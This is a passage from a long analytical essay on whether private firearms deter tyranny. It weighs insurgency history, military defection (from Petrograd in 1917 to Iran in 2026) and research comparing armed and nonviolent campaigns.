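The case is a poor test of whether armed citizens deter tyranny. Pretti was one man facing several officers, he apparently made no attempt to use his weapon, and nobody had organised armed resistance. Within days the administration removed the Border Patrol commander who had led the operation, and it began withdrawing officers the following month. The pressure on it came from videos, mass protests and criticism from both parties, not from armed citizens. Officers who know that many Minnesotans carry guns may have been more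 careful in other encounters, or quicker to shoot. Finding out which would require records of many encounters with armed and unarmed people.

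## Whether civilian rifles still matter against a modern army

The claim that technology has made private arms useless predates the tank. In the revolutions of 1848, citizens of Paris, Vienna and Berlin fought soldiers from behind barricades, and Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, expected workers to take power in much the same way. By 1895 he had changed his mind, and in *Introduction to Karl Marx's The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850* he told German socialists that barricade fighting was "largely outdated" and that they were doing far better by winning votes.

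His reasons were mostly technical. An infantryman's rifle now shot four times as far as the gun of 1848, ten times as accurately and ten times as fast, and a single explosive shell could demolish the best barricade. Railways could more than double a city's garrison in a day. The long, straight, wide streets in the newer districts of big cities gave rifles and cannon a clear field of fire. Rebels in 1848 had made their own ammunition from powder and lead, but the newer rifles needed factory-made cartridges, and cartridges made for one type would not fit another. The hunting guns in a city's gun shops were no match for army rifles, even at close range.

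Engels thought barricades had rarely beaten soldiers, even in 1848. In his view, the rebels won when barricades gave the troops time to lose heart and the officers time to lose their nerve, but even brave rebels lost if the soldiers stayed reliable and their commanders had a free hand. He still expected some street fighting in future revolutions, but late in the struggle and with much larger forces. The Moscow rising of December 1905 fitted his account. Workers put up barricades across the city, the government sent a guards regiment by rail from St Petersburg, and artillery helped end the rising in less than two weeks.

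George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that despotism tends to flourish when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that when the weapon is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He credited the success of the American and French revolutions to the flintlock musket, which almost any country could make. He thought every military advance since the breech-loading rifle had strengthened the state against the individual.

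Orwell's rule is about whichever weapon dominates the battlefield, so it gives rifle owners little reassurance in an age of bombers. It also has exceptions, as Orwell admitted. Medieval England required ordinary men to practise with the longbow, yet few of them had any say in government, and the king's men crushed the Peasants' Revolt of 1381. Gunpowder is also hard to fit to the rule. Orwell repeated the common view that it helped the middle classes to overthrow feudalism, while Fletcher had blamed it for giving kings a pretext to keep standing armies.

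Orwell expected the atomic bomb to leave subject peoples with even less hope of freedom. Within about thirty years, nearly all the European colonies in Asia and Africa were independent. Many became independent without a war, but people in Algeria, Vietnam and elsewhere fought for independence with cheap weapons. Orwell had allowed that a method of fighting not dependent on heavy industry might reverse the trend, and guerrilla warfare may have been that method.

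### What an army has that rifle owners lack

In *Revolt of the Masses* (1995), Charles Dunlap, an American air force colonel and military lawyer, set out the modern case against the armed citizenry in detail. Wayne LaPierre of the National Rifle Association had claimed that no modern army in the twentieth century had defeated a determined people with access to small arms. Dunlap replied that owning a gun does not make anyone a soldier. In the Falklands in 1982 and the Gulf in 1991, professional forces routed conscripts who had more military training and much heavier weapons than American gun owners have.

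An army's advantages go well beyond better guns. The table lists the main ones and how insurgents have tried to cope with them.

| What an army has | What it does to people with rifles | How insurgents have coped |
|---|---|---|
| Armour | Lets soldiers advance through rifle fire | Mines and roadside bombs |
| Aircraft | Find and attack groups from beyond rifle range, and move troops quickly | Small groups that hide among civilians |
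| Communications | Bring help to a unit under attack within minutes | Couriers and meetings, which are slow |
| Intelligence | Identifies members and suppliers before they act | Small cells and the silence of neighbours |
| Logistics | Supplies ammunition, fuel, food and medical care for months | Foreign suppliers, captured stocks and local taxes |
| Command | Makes thousands of people act on one plan | Years of political organisation |

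Most of these coping methods require something that a gun doesn't provide. Some also have drawbacks. Fighters who scatter to avoid aircraft, for instance, cannot hold a town or protect the people who live there.

Dunlap stresses the shock of facing heavy weapons. In 1787, during Shays' Rebellion, indebted Massachusetts farmers marched on the federal arsenal at Springfield. The militia defending it fired cannon into them, killing four, and the rest fled. Dunlap also quotes George Washington, who had commanded both militia and regulars: "No militia will ever acquire the habits necessary to resist a regular force". Madison, writing a few years after the Revolutionary War, drew nearly the opposite lesson from it.

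Trained units also hold together better. Dunlap cites two American divisions that fought side by side in North Africa in the Second World War. The regular division had almost no cases of battle fatigue, while the other, made up of men fresh from civilian life, was nearly incapacitated. One pair of divisions is limited evidence, but gun owners who had never trained together would be less prepared than either.

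His most original point is that the rebels LaPierre admired had no legal right to own guns. They got their weapons from foreign sponsors or from the government's own troops, so the right seems unnecessary even if armed revolt works. The Fabius Maximus blog post *Will the Second Amendment protect us from the US military?* makes a similar argument, that insurgents can usually find guns and the hard part is recruiting and organising people.

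Guns already in private hands might still help rebels to get started. Yoweri Museveni began his war against Uganda's government in February 1981 with a few dozen men and, by his movement's account, 27 guns. A few privately owned rifles could have served them just as well. They first attacked a military training school, hoping to seize more guns, and five years later they captured the capital. But the army they faced was so divided that it had overthrown its own president six months earlier.

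### How weaker fighters outlast stronger armies

Defenders of private arms can accept most of Dunlap's argument and still point out that the stronger army often withdraws. Henry Kissinger, soon to be President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose", whereas a conventional army loses if it does not win. Guerrillas avoid battles they would lose, hide among the population and wait for the government or its voters to tire of the war.

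Vietnam is the usual example of guerrillas defeating a modern army, but Dunlap objects that guerrillas did not win there. When the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas of the south, came into the open in the 1968 Tet offensive, American and South Vietnamese troops destroyed most of their forces. South Vietnam fell in 1975 to 22 North Vietnamese divisions with tanks, missiles and heavy artillery. The French had also lost to heavy weapons, at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, when more than 200 guns and mortars fired about 130,000 rounds at their garrison.

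Dunlap is right about the weapons, but the North Vietnamese divisions of 1975 met no American troops. The United States had withdrawn two years earlier, after about 58,000 Americans had died and public support for the war had collapsed. Harry Summers, an American colonel whom Dunlap cites as an authority, recalled telling a North Vietnamese officer that his side had never beaten the Americans on the battlefield. The officer replied that this might be so, but it was "also irrelevant".

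The Vietnam War is good evidence that an army can win its battles and lose the war, but poor evidence that civilians with private rifles can defeat one. The side that wore the Americans down included North Vietnam, a state with a regular army, Soviet and Chinese supplies, and bases in Laos and Cambodia. Vietnam's government later put military deaths on that side at 1.1 million.

Dunlap stresses that many more rebels and civilians than soldiers die in such wars, but most of his examples ended with the army leaving.

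| Conflict | Deaths on the weaker side for each soldier killed, from Dunlap's figures | What the army did |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, 1944 | More than 20 | Crushed the rising and razed much of the city |
| Algeria, 1954–62 | 7 | Won most of the fighting, then withdrew |
| Mogadishu, 1993 | About 19 | Left Somalia within six months |
| Chechnya, 1994–95 | More than 4 | Took the capital, lost it in 1996 and withdrew |

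The ratios are rough, and the Warsaw figure includes tens of thousands of civilians whom German forces massacred. Even so, losses alone clearly do not decide these wars. France could give up Algeria because most French voters no longer thought it worth fighting for, and American leaders had little at stake in Somalia. Nazi Germany faced no such limits when it put down the Warsaw rising.

Dunlap was writing just after Russian artillery had driven Chechen fighters from Grozny, their capital, and he used the battle to show what heavy weapons can do. The Chechens retook the city the following year, and Russia agreed to leave. But Russia regarded Chechnya as its own territory and was willing to fight for it again. In 1999 Russian troops came back, destroyed much of Grozny and brought Chechnya under a government loyal to Moscow.

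Dunlap credits the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan in 1989 to the Stinger, a portable anti-aircraft missile that the United States gave the rebels. That is doubtful, since Mikhail Gorbachev had told colleagues in October 1985 that he wanted to withdraw, almost a year before the rebels fired their first Stingers. But well before the missiles arrived, the rebels already relied on foreign money and weapons, and on bases in Pakistan.

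The American war in Afghanistan is harder to reconcile with Dunlap's argument. The Taliban had no armoured divisions and too few Stingers to matter. They fought for twenty years with rifles, machine guns, rocket-propelled grenades and home-made bombs, and in August 2021 they took Kabul before the last American troops had left. Nearly 2,500 American service members had died, a small fraction of the toll in Vietnam, so an insurgency may not need to kill many soldiers to make a foreign government give up. However, the Taliban also had a refuge in Pakistan and a disciplined organisation, and their bombs killed more Americans than their rifles did.

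### Two centuries of insurgencies

Each side of this debate can pick individual wars that support its view. Lyall and Wilson, in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), compared 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. States won about four-fifths of those that began before the First World War but only about two-fifths of those that began after it, even though their weapons had improved enormously.

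Jason Lyall, a political scientist, and Isaiah Wilson, an army officer, argue that mechanisation made armies worse at fighting insurgents. Nineteenth-century soldiers travelled on foot and took much of their food from villages, so they had to deal with the people who lived there. A mechanised army brings supplies from its own bases and drives past the villages. It learns less about who is helping the insurgents, so it punishes the wrong people and fails to protect those who might have helped it. These mistakes bring the insurgents new recruits.

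Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation by how many soldiers an army had for each vehicle. More mechanised armies were more likely to lose to guerrillas. So were foreign occupiers, and states whose opponents had outside support. Rough terrain made no measurable difference, although many people assume it favours guerrillas. The study also compares two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, a heavily mechanised one north of Baghdad and an airborne one around Mosul that patrolled more on foot. The airborne soldiers gathered better information and used force more selectively.

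If Lyall and Wilson are right, tanks and armoured vehicles may be less of an advantage against rebels than Dunlap supposed. That would weaken the most common objection to the armed-citizenry argument. But it would not show that rifles beat tanks, since Lyall and Wilson attribute armies' losses to not knowing whom to fight.

The statistical link also has other possible explanations. Armies mechanised in the same century that nationalism spread, colonies broke away and rival powers armed each other's rebels. Earlier states were also freer to starve, deport or massacre populations that supported insurgents. The study allows for some of these differences, but it is observational and cannot fully separate the effect of mechanisation from that of other changes.

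Soldiers who fought in Iraq and Afghanistan often disagree with the finding. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* reports that they found mechanised units critical for attacking well-armed insurgents, while some scholars think troops on foot do better. The most recent challenge is Carrie Lee's *Counterinsurgency Myths & Methods* (2025). Lee, a specialist in relations between armies and governments, re-examined the case of Tal Afar, an Iraqi city that the American army had held up as a model of winning people over, and concluded that the army had actually won by force.

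In the spring of 2005 insurgents controlled Tal Afar, and the small American unit responsible for it could no longer enter without heavy losses. An armoured cavalry regiment under Colonel H. R. McMaster spent the summer driving tanks through the streets to draw fire and locate the insurgents. Troops then built an earth wall 12 miles long around the city. In September some 8,000 soldiers attacked, after about forty bombing raids in one night. They killed more than 150 insurgents, detained over 600 people and ordered civilians out of the most dangerous district. Six American soldiers died. The regiment then set up 26 outposts in the city and kept patrolling. It started recruiting police in earnest and rebuilding only after that.

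Lee argues that money, foot patrols and talks with tribal leaders helped only once this force had reduced the violence. Armoured vehicles mattered because they could survive rifle fire and roadside bombs while soldiers collected information that local people would not give them. At least in this city, that contradicts the mechanism in Lyall and Wilson's study.

One city cannot overturn an average over 286 wars, and the calm in Tal Afar did not last. A truck bomb killed about 150 people there in 2007, and the Islamic State captured the city in 2014. Troop numbers may also explain more than vehicles do. Tal Afar lay in the region the airborne division had held with some success in 2003 and 2004. A much smaller force replaced that division, and according to Lee, one under-manned battalion was covering nearly 10,000 square miles before McMaster arrived.

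Lee also calls it a myth that civilian casualties prevent an army from succeeding. This weakens the armed-citizenry argument. If an army can suppress an insurgency without first winning people's goodwill, an already unpopular ruler has less reason to fear one.

### A government that cannot go home

All these foreign armies could leave, but a regime fighting in its own country cannot, and its leaders may face prison or death if they lose. Dunlap thinks this makes colonial wars a poor guide to domestic tyranny. He adds that if a tyrant weighs costs and benefits, citizens will too, and many may submit first.

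The model from the first section can show how much the difference matters. There a ruler gained G if he succeeded and lost L if he failed. Suppose now that the war has started and that giving up means losing L for certain. He fights on as long as the further cost of the war is below

(1 − q)(G + L)

where q is still his chance of failure. Take G as 100 and q as 0.5. A domestic ruler who would lose 200 by giving up fights on until the further cost reaches 150. A foreign government that would lose only 20, mostly in prestige, stops at 60. The numbers are invented, but for any given q the ruler with more to lose will bear more.

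A ruler who expects prison if he fails has a strong reason not to try to seize power, which helps the deterrence argument. Once he has tried, the same fear gives him a strong reason to keep fighting. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the domestic ruler's limit falls from 150 to 30, so persuading him that he will lose may do more to end the war than inflicting more losses on him.

Sri Lanka's government fought the Tamil Tigers for 26 years. The Tigers were far better armed than any group of gun owners, with artillery, a small navy and a few light aircraft. The army destroyed them in 2009, and a United Nations panel found that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died in the last months. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's forces bombed rebel districts of their own cities. Rebels drove him out in December 2024, after more than 13 years and over half a million deaths. By then his army had largely stopped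 fighting, and his foreign allies were busy elsewhere.

The Boers, farmers of Dutch descent in southern Africa who fought Britain from 1899 to 1902, are perhaps the closest historical match for LaPierre's armed people. Dunlap calls them superb marksmen who sometimes beat British regulars. Britain responded by burning their farms, killing their livestock and putting their families in concentration camps, where about 28,000 Boers died, most of them children. Thousands of black Africans died in separate camps. The Boers surrendered, but the peace terms promised them eventual self-government, which they had within five years. Their resistance had some value as a bargaining tool, but they lost a large part of a generation.

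A home government also starts with more of the information that Lyall and Wilson think modern armies lack. Its soldiers speak the language, and it has police stations, tax records and informers in every town. Dunlap argued in 1995 that banks, telephones and transport records already made it hard for serious insurgents in rich countries to hide. An American tyrant would also have supporters. Dunlap thought he would probably keep up an appearance of legality, so rebels might have to fight other gun owners who believed they were defending the law.

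Rebels in a rich country such as the United States would also lack much of what helped the Vietnamese communists and the Taliban. They might find a foreign power willing to send weapons, but neither Canada nor Mexico would have much reason to risk a war by sheltering them. They would have no party or army that had spent years preparing. But they would know their own districts well, and many would be veterans.

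The defenders' strongest reply is that a government fighting at home damages the country that pays for its army. Iraqi insurgents could not reach the American factories that made the ammunition, or the families of the soldiers who fired it. A civil war disrupts power, transport and tax collection for both sides. In December 2022, gunfire at two electrical substations in North Carolina cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some for days. Such damage hurts ordinary households and businesses first, as it did there. A ruler can sometimes bear the loss better than they can, especially if oil or foreign aid pays his troops. Assad kept fighting while Syria's economy shrank by more than half.

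A government would also need many people to hold the country down. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommended at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 residents, which would be about 6.8 million for the whole United States. Active-duty troops, reserves and police together come to roughly 2.9 million, or between eight and nine per 1,000, and many of them work in offices, on ships or overseas. The force that took Tal Afar, a city of perhaps 250,000 people, amounted to about 32 per 1,000.

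The manual's figure is a rule of thumb with little evidence behind it, and a government would not need to occupy places that supported it or stayed quiet. Still, the arithmetic is the defenders' best argument. Simultaneous uprisings could leave a government with too few people to repeat Tal Afar everywhere. It would have to choose which areas to hold, rely on loyal civilians or use more destructive methods where it lacked troops.

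### What rifles can still do

Private arms could check tyranny in three ways, and outright victory is the hardest to defend. Civilians with rifles have little chance against a modern army that stays united and is willing to fight them. Scalia allowed in *Heller* that this might be true. Rebels have defeated governments at home, but usually after forming an army with captured or foreign weapons, and often against troops who were already collapsing as a force.

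Armed citizens can still plausibly deter repression by making it more dangerous, where the government can safely back down. A ruler may drop an unpopular tax, tolerate a defiant region or offer better peace terms because enforcement would be too bloody, but he is much less likely to give up power for that reason. French's modest version of the argument therefore applies better to particular acts of oppression than to a tyrant whose survival is at stake. It is also strongest before anyone tries to seize power, when a cautious would-be usurper can still decide that the attempt is not worth the risk.

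Defection is still the most plausible way for rebels to defeat a modern army, because it does not require them to match the army's weapons. Engels thought defection had decided the street battles of 1848, when the two sides' weapons were still fairly equal. Losing a unit would weaken a government more if it had few troops. It is less certain whether civilian rifles would lead soldiers to defect or to unite against the rebels.

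Dunlap thinks civilian rifles no longer matter, and relies instead on soldiers to resist tyranny. He argues that modern weapons require educated people who can make decisions for themselves, and that such people are hard to turn into a tool of despotism. The German army of the Second World War is a counterexample, because it trained even its junior leaders to use their own judgement and still served a tyranny almost to the end.

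## Why rulers have needed soldiers who will obey

Engels and Dunlap, writing a century apart, both thought that the success of a rising depended less on the rebels' weapons than on what the government's soldiers decided to do. The English writer Katharine Chorley devoted a book to this idea, *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943). According to a review in The Spectator, *Armies and Revolutions* (1944), she argued that the political position of the armed forces, and what they do as a result, generally decides whether a revolution succeeds.

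Chorley argued that a government that fully controls its army and is free to use it has an advantage no rebel force can overcome. Rebels therefore need the army to break up or stand aside, unless distance or public opinion holds the government back. She doubted that political feeling alone often broke the discipline of ordinary soldiers; defeat in war broke it far more reliably.

*Armies and the Art of Revolution Revisited* (Goodwin 2015) calls the original book a neglected classic, but its thesis is now widely accepted. *Armies and Revolutions* (Barany 2013) takes it as known that a revolution's success largely depends on how the regular army responds. The thesis is circular if one judges loyalty by results, since any army that fails to stop a revolution looks unreliable afterwards. To be useful, it needs to explain why soldiers refuse orders.

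### How refusal spreads

A soldier facing a crowd may see neighbours, relatives or people of his own faith in it, and he may agree with them. But if he refuses orders alone, he risks being imprisoned or shot, whereas a regiment that refuses together may be safe because nobody nearby is strong enough to punish it. So soldiers watch one another to judge whether the rest will obey.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the general pattern in 1978. Suppose each of 100 soldiers will refuse to fire once a certain number of others have refused. One man will refuse even if nobody else has, the next needs one other to refuse first, the next needs two, and so on up to a man who needs 99. The first refusal sets off the second, and soon all 100 have refused. But if a man who needs two others replaces the man who needs one, the first soldier refuses, nobody follows, and the officers arrest and court-martial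 him, even though the two groups are almost identical.

This helps explain why an army's collapse surprises almost everyone, including the ruler, since soldiers hide their doubts until it is safe to show them. It also explains some standard precautions, such as bringing in troops from distant provinces, keeping units apart and making an example of the first man to disobey.

The mutiny that brought down the Russian tsar in 1917 spread this way. Strikes and protests over bread began in Petrograd, the capital, on 8 March (late February in the calendar Russia then used). On 11 March soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on a crowd and killed dozens of people. They argued overnight, and in the morning they refused to go out again. One of them shot their commander. They went to the neighbouring barracks to bring out other regiments, since a larger mutiny would be harder to punish. By one common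 count, about 10,000 soldiers had mutinied that morning, 67,000 by evening and 127,000 by the next evening, out of a garrison of roughly 170,000. Nicholas II abdicated on 15 March, after his generals advised him to.

Petrograd's workers got most of their guns from the soldiers and the arsenal after the mutiny had begun. In Moscow in 1905, workers had some guns and many barricades but lost because enough soldiers obeyed orders. The comparison supports Chorley, including her point about war, since by 1917 Russia had suffered more than two years of terrible losses at the front.

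The new government could not rely on the army to contain further unrest either, according to History News Network's *Don't Overestimate the Cohesion of the Military during Revolutionary Moments*. The Bolsheviks seized power within months, and the old army disintegrated.

### Armies that split and armies that held

In Iran in 1978 and 1979, the revolution's leaders worked to make it safer for soldiers to disobey. Ayatollah Khomeini told protesters to offer soldiers a chance to defect instead of confronting them, and his supporters set up networks to provide for deserters and their families, according to The SAIS Observer's *Why the Iranian Protests Didn’t Topple the Regime (Yet)* (2026). By early 1979 as many as 1,000 soldiers a day may have been deserting. In February air force technicians mutinied at a base in Tehran, and commanders soon declared the army neutral.

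Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had favoured his police and kept the army small and poor. In January 2011 the army protected protesters from the police, and he fled. The popular story that the army's chief refused an order to shoot is disputed, but the army clearly did not save Ben Ali. Egypt's Hosni Mubarak fell the next month. The Business Standard's *Authoritarian regimes collapse suddenly* argues that he might have survived the demonstrations if his generals had not decided to sacrifice him to save themselves.

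Bahrain and Syria had uprisings in the same year, and their rulers kept the forces they needed.

| Uprising | The ruler's forces | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1917 | Mostly recruits and reservists who dreaded the front | Fired at first, then mutinied within days |
| Iran, 1979 | A large conscript army under royalist officers | Fired on crowds, lost deserters, then declared neutrality |
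| Tunisia, 2011 | A small army that the president had neglected | Protected protesters |
| Bahrain, 2011 | Sunni troops, many of them foreigners, facing a mainly Shia crowd | Obeyed, with Saudi and Emirati support |
| Syria, 2011 | Conscripts, with elite units drawn largely from the president's Alawite minority | Elite units obeyed while many conscripts deserted |

In Syria tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, but they mostly left individually or in small groups. The government kept doubtful units in barracks and sent trusted ones to fight. Their officers expected to lose their positions, and perhaps their lives, if Bashar al-Assad fell. Tunisia's generals did not have this fear. Troops' expectations about what will happen to them after the ruler falls seem to matter at least as much as their ties to the crowd. A commentary published by the exile broadcaster Iran International similarly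 argues that officers need to believe their institution will survive a change of regime.

The same commentary cites the Philippines in 1986, where senior commanders defected and the defection spread within days. The troops who stayed loyal then had to consider fighting other armed soldiers. Defectors may therefore pose the armed threat that civilians are supposed to pose in the armed-citizenry argument, and they have training and officers.

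Conscript armies used violence against protesters as often as volunteer armies did, according to research on more than 36,000 days of protest around the world from 1997 to 2015. Governments were more likely to deploy conscripts. Max Margulies and Emily Stranger report these findings, from research by one of them, in Good Authority's *Why Iran’s conscript army didn’t side with protesters* (2026). They dispute the conclusion many scholars drew from the Arab uprisings, that conscript armies are especially likely to side with protesters because conscripts come from the general population. They point out that conscription rarely reaches everyone, and that rulers can exclude groups they distrust or give them jobs away from the fighting. Rulers can also build a second force of hand-picked men and use it instead of the army.

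These findings count against a version of the argument that some founders favoured, that a government that draws its soldiers from the people cannot turn them against the people. They also cast some doubt on Barany's belief that one can make a well-informed guess about how generals will respond. Margulies and Stranger think the military's choice is hard to predict, regardless of who serves in it.

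### Iran in January 2026

Iran's government has a second force of the kind Margulies and Stranger describe. Soon after the 1979 revolution, the new rulers founded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps to protect it. The Guard is separate from the regular army and controls a paramilitary organisation called the Basij. Events in the winter of 2025–26 tested the loyalty of both the Guard and the Basij.

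Protests over the economy began in Iran on 28 December 2025, spread to all 31 provinces and turned into demands for political change. On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet and telephones. Over the next days, according to witnesses and videos described in the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), special police, Revolutionary Guards, Basij and plainclothes men deployed to the protests, and security forces fired on crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the UN Human Rights Council in September that 8 and 9 January were the deadliest days, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). She said none of the protesters and bystanders the forces shot had posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

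Nobody has established how many people died. On 21 January, an Iranian state foundation announced 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces, and the government later published 3,038 names. A rights group that the UN mission considers credible estimated more than 7,000 deaths, including at least 200 members of the security forces. The *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* gives a range of about 12,000 to 20,000. The UN mission believes the true number may be significantly higher than the government's. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission found killings "on a massive scale in all provinces" and concluded that many of the abuses amounted to crimes against humanity.

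The evidence of defection is thinner. The Algemeiner's *Iran Regime Defections Mount Amid Crackdown, Trump Threat* relayed an unconfirmed Israeli television report, which cited Western intelligence sources, that hundreds of junior and mid-level officers had defected from the Guards and the Basij. The Jerusalem Post published an account, given through an intermediary, by a Guard member who stopped reporting for duty on 8 January and cited severe depression. But *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, found few credible signs of high-level defection that month. *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands* (Asadzade, 2026) found no credible reports of significant defections from the Guards or the military leadership, even after American and Israeli air strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February.

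Some soldiers probably did refuse, but too few to matter. The government also reportedly took precautions. Khamenei is said to have put the Guards in charge partly because he feared that the police and regular army might defect, and Long War Journal's *Tehran regime fears defections as Iran’s nationwide movement defies containment* (2026) reports that more than 800 fighters from Lebanese and Iraqi militias joined the crackdown. As foreigners, they were unlikely to have relatives among the protesters. The repression worked, at least for a time, and by mid-January the protests had almost stopped.

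### Mass armies and the vote

Rulers need soldiers to fight wars abroad as well as to control crowds at home, and some scholars think this need helped ordinary people win political rights. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski ranked societies by what he called the military participation ratio, the share of the population that serves in war. He argued that rulers who need many people to fight have to treat them better, which reduces inequality. He also thought it mattered how easily a government could suppress its people, which depends partly on who can get effective weapons.

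The economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni modeled part of this formally in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008). A ruling elite can conscript men, but it cannot easily make them fight hard. It could promise to share its wealth after the war, but soldiers may expect it to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving them the vote solves the problem, because voters can redistribute the wealth themselves.

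In the model, democracy is most likely when the foreign threat is moderate. If the threat is small, the elite doesn't need to offer anything. If it is very large, the elite will go on needing its soldiers, so the soldiers can believe its promises without having the vote.

Some countries extended the vote while they were conscripting soldiers. Britain gave the vote to almost all men, and to most women over 30, in 1918, and let men who had served in the war vote from the age of 19. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle" after the country expanded conscription in 1901, and nearly all men had the vote by 1909. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-old men for the Vietnam War.

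Military service and political rights have not always gone together. Prussia conscripted widely from 1814 but kept a state franchise that favoured the rich until 1918. Black Americans fought in both world wars while Southern states stopped most of them from voting at home. North Korea today has more than a million troops and no free elections. New Zealand, by contrast, gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Wars also coincided with strikes, strong labour parties and fear of revolution, any of which could have persuaded an elite to share power. Mass service probably strengthened people's demands where they could already organise, without being enough by itself.

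In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared the armed forces of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 to explain why mass armies appeared. They found that railways, which could move and supply huge numbers of men, did more to enlarge armies than the French Revolution did. Armies shrank in the late twentieth century because weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made large forces less useful. If Andreski was right, people lost some bargaining power as armies shrank, even though no one took a right away from them, and they could lose more if machines replaced soldiers.

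Conscripts had power because the state needed their service. That power didn't depend on having guns at home, since the state issued their rifles.

### The record of armed and unarmed campaigns

If soldiers decide the outcome, a movement has to choose the methods most likely to win them over. Political scientist Erica Chenoweth began studying the question in 2006, suspecting that only violence had brought about major political change (Harvard Gazette, 2019). In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2008) concluded the opposite.

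Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of them attempts to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or gain independence. They found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Among campaigns that faced a crackdown, nonviolent ones were six times more likely to succeed.

They explain the gap largely by how many people take part and how many of the government's supporters defect. Far more people will join a march or a strike than a guerrilla band, and a larger crowd is more likely to include the families and friends of soldiers and officials. An armed campaign gives the government an excuse for violence and is less likely to make the government's supporters change sides.

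However, movements may turn to violence because peaceful protest has already failed or because their opponent is especially brutal. Armed campaigns would then succeed less often even if violence itself did not reduce their chances. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted statistically for differences between regimes, but nobody can measure how determined a ruler was before the campaign began. Campaigns that a government crushed at the start may also be missing from the data.

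A second criticism concerns what counts as nonviolent. Chenoweth and Stephan classed each campaign by its main method, so a campaign could count as nonviolent even if some participants rioted. A well-known later example is Egypt in 2011, where crowds burned dozens of police stations and the police largely vanished from the streets before the army chose a side. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), studied 103 undemocratic countries from 1990 to 2004 and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the original data left out some campaigns and classed others as nonviolent even though protesters had used unarmed violence.

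These critics weaken the claim that strict nonviolence works best. They give much less support to the case for private guns, because throwing stones and petrol bombs is different from armed insurgency, which did so badly in the comparison.

Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. About 70 per cent of major campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but only about 30 per cent from 2010 to 2017, according to figures from Chenoweth in Sojourners' *Why Today's Protests Are Easier to Start…and Less Successful*. Governments have learned to respond more cleverly, but in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) Chenoweth also blames changes in the movements. Their average peak size fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010, and they came to rely too much on street demonstrations, which are easier to organise than strikes but put less pressure on a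 government. By Chenoweth's count, armed campaigns did even worse in the 2010s, so the decline is not a reason to take up arms.

### What guns do to a soldier's choice

Defenders of private guns reply that a soldier who fires on an unarmed crowd runs almost no risk. Thousands of Iranians died in January 2026 facing armed men who had little to fear from them. If people in the crowd can shoot back, the argument goes, each soldier has a personal reason to stay in barracks.

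Whether that reason wins depends on what else changes. Suppose a soldier would feel guilt g if he fired on the crowd and would face danger d from it. If he refuses and the mutiny fails, he suffers a punishment S, and the chance that it fails is p. He refuses when

g + d > pS

As an invented example, if S is 100 and p is 0.6, the right-hand side is 60. With an unarmed crowd, g might be 50 and d 5, for a total of 55, so the soldier obeys. If guns raise d to 20 and change nothing else, the total is 70 and he refuses, as defenders of an armed citizenry expect. But he will probably feel less guilt about shooting at people who may shoot him. If g falls to 30, the total is 50 and he still obeys.

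The danger from an armed crowd gives a soldier a reason to refuse orders only if refusing makes him safer. The officers who could punish him are usually closer than the crowd, and a conscript may doubt that the crowd will let him surrender. Khomeini's instructions addressed this fear.

Guns can also change p. In Tehran in February 1979, civilians and guerrillas with weapons, many of them captured, helped mutinous air force technicians hold off the Imperial Guard. Once part of an army has broken away, armed civilians can make its mutiny less likely to fail. They help most at that stage, which is also when guns are easiest to get from the mutineers.

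Rulers often seem to want their soldiers to believe the crowd is armed. According to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian regime reaching out to the regular army*, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, suggested that Iran's government may have called protesters terrorists to make its forces more willing to kill and less likely to defect. RUSI describes unverified accounts of armed agitators among the protesters and of as many as 200 dead officers, and says the government used a story of foreign infiltration to justify the crackdown. Staying unarmed does not prevent such accusations, but it makes them harder to believe for a soldier who can see the crowd.

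In 2015, Chenoweth and the sociologist Kurt Schock tested whether an armed group fighting alongside a peaceful movement helps it by making the government more willing to deal with the moderates. They found no general benefit, and some sign that armed groups reduced participation. Their evidence concerns organised armed campaigns, so it doesn't settle what effect scattered gun owners in a crowd would have. But it doesn't support the view that private arms usually lead soldiers to side with protesters.

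### Soldiers who did fire

Human soldiers are an unreliable check on tyranny. The Egyptian army that let Mubarak fall in 2011 removed his elected successor in July 2013. The next month, security forces broke up a protest camp in Cairo, and Human Rights Watch counted at least 817 dead.

In Beijing in May 1989, residents surrounded army convoys and talked to the soldiers, and the troops withdrew. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters. China's leaders replaced Xu, whom they later imprisoned, brought in more units from other provinces, and tried again on the night of 3 June. Xu's refusal did not spread, and his old army took part in the attack, which killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands.

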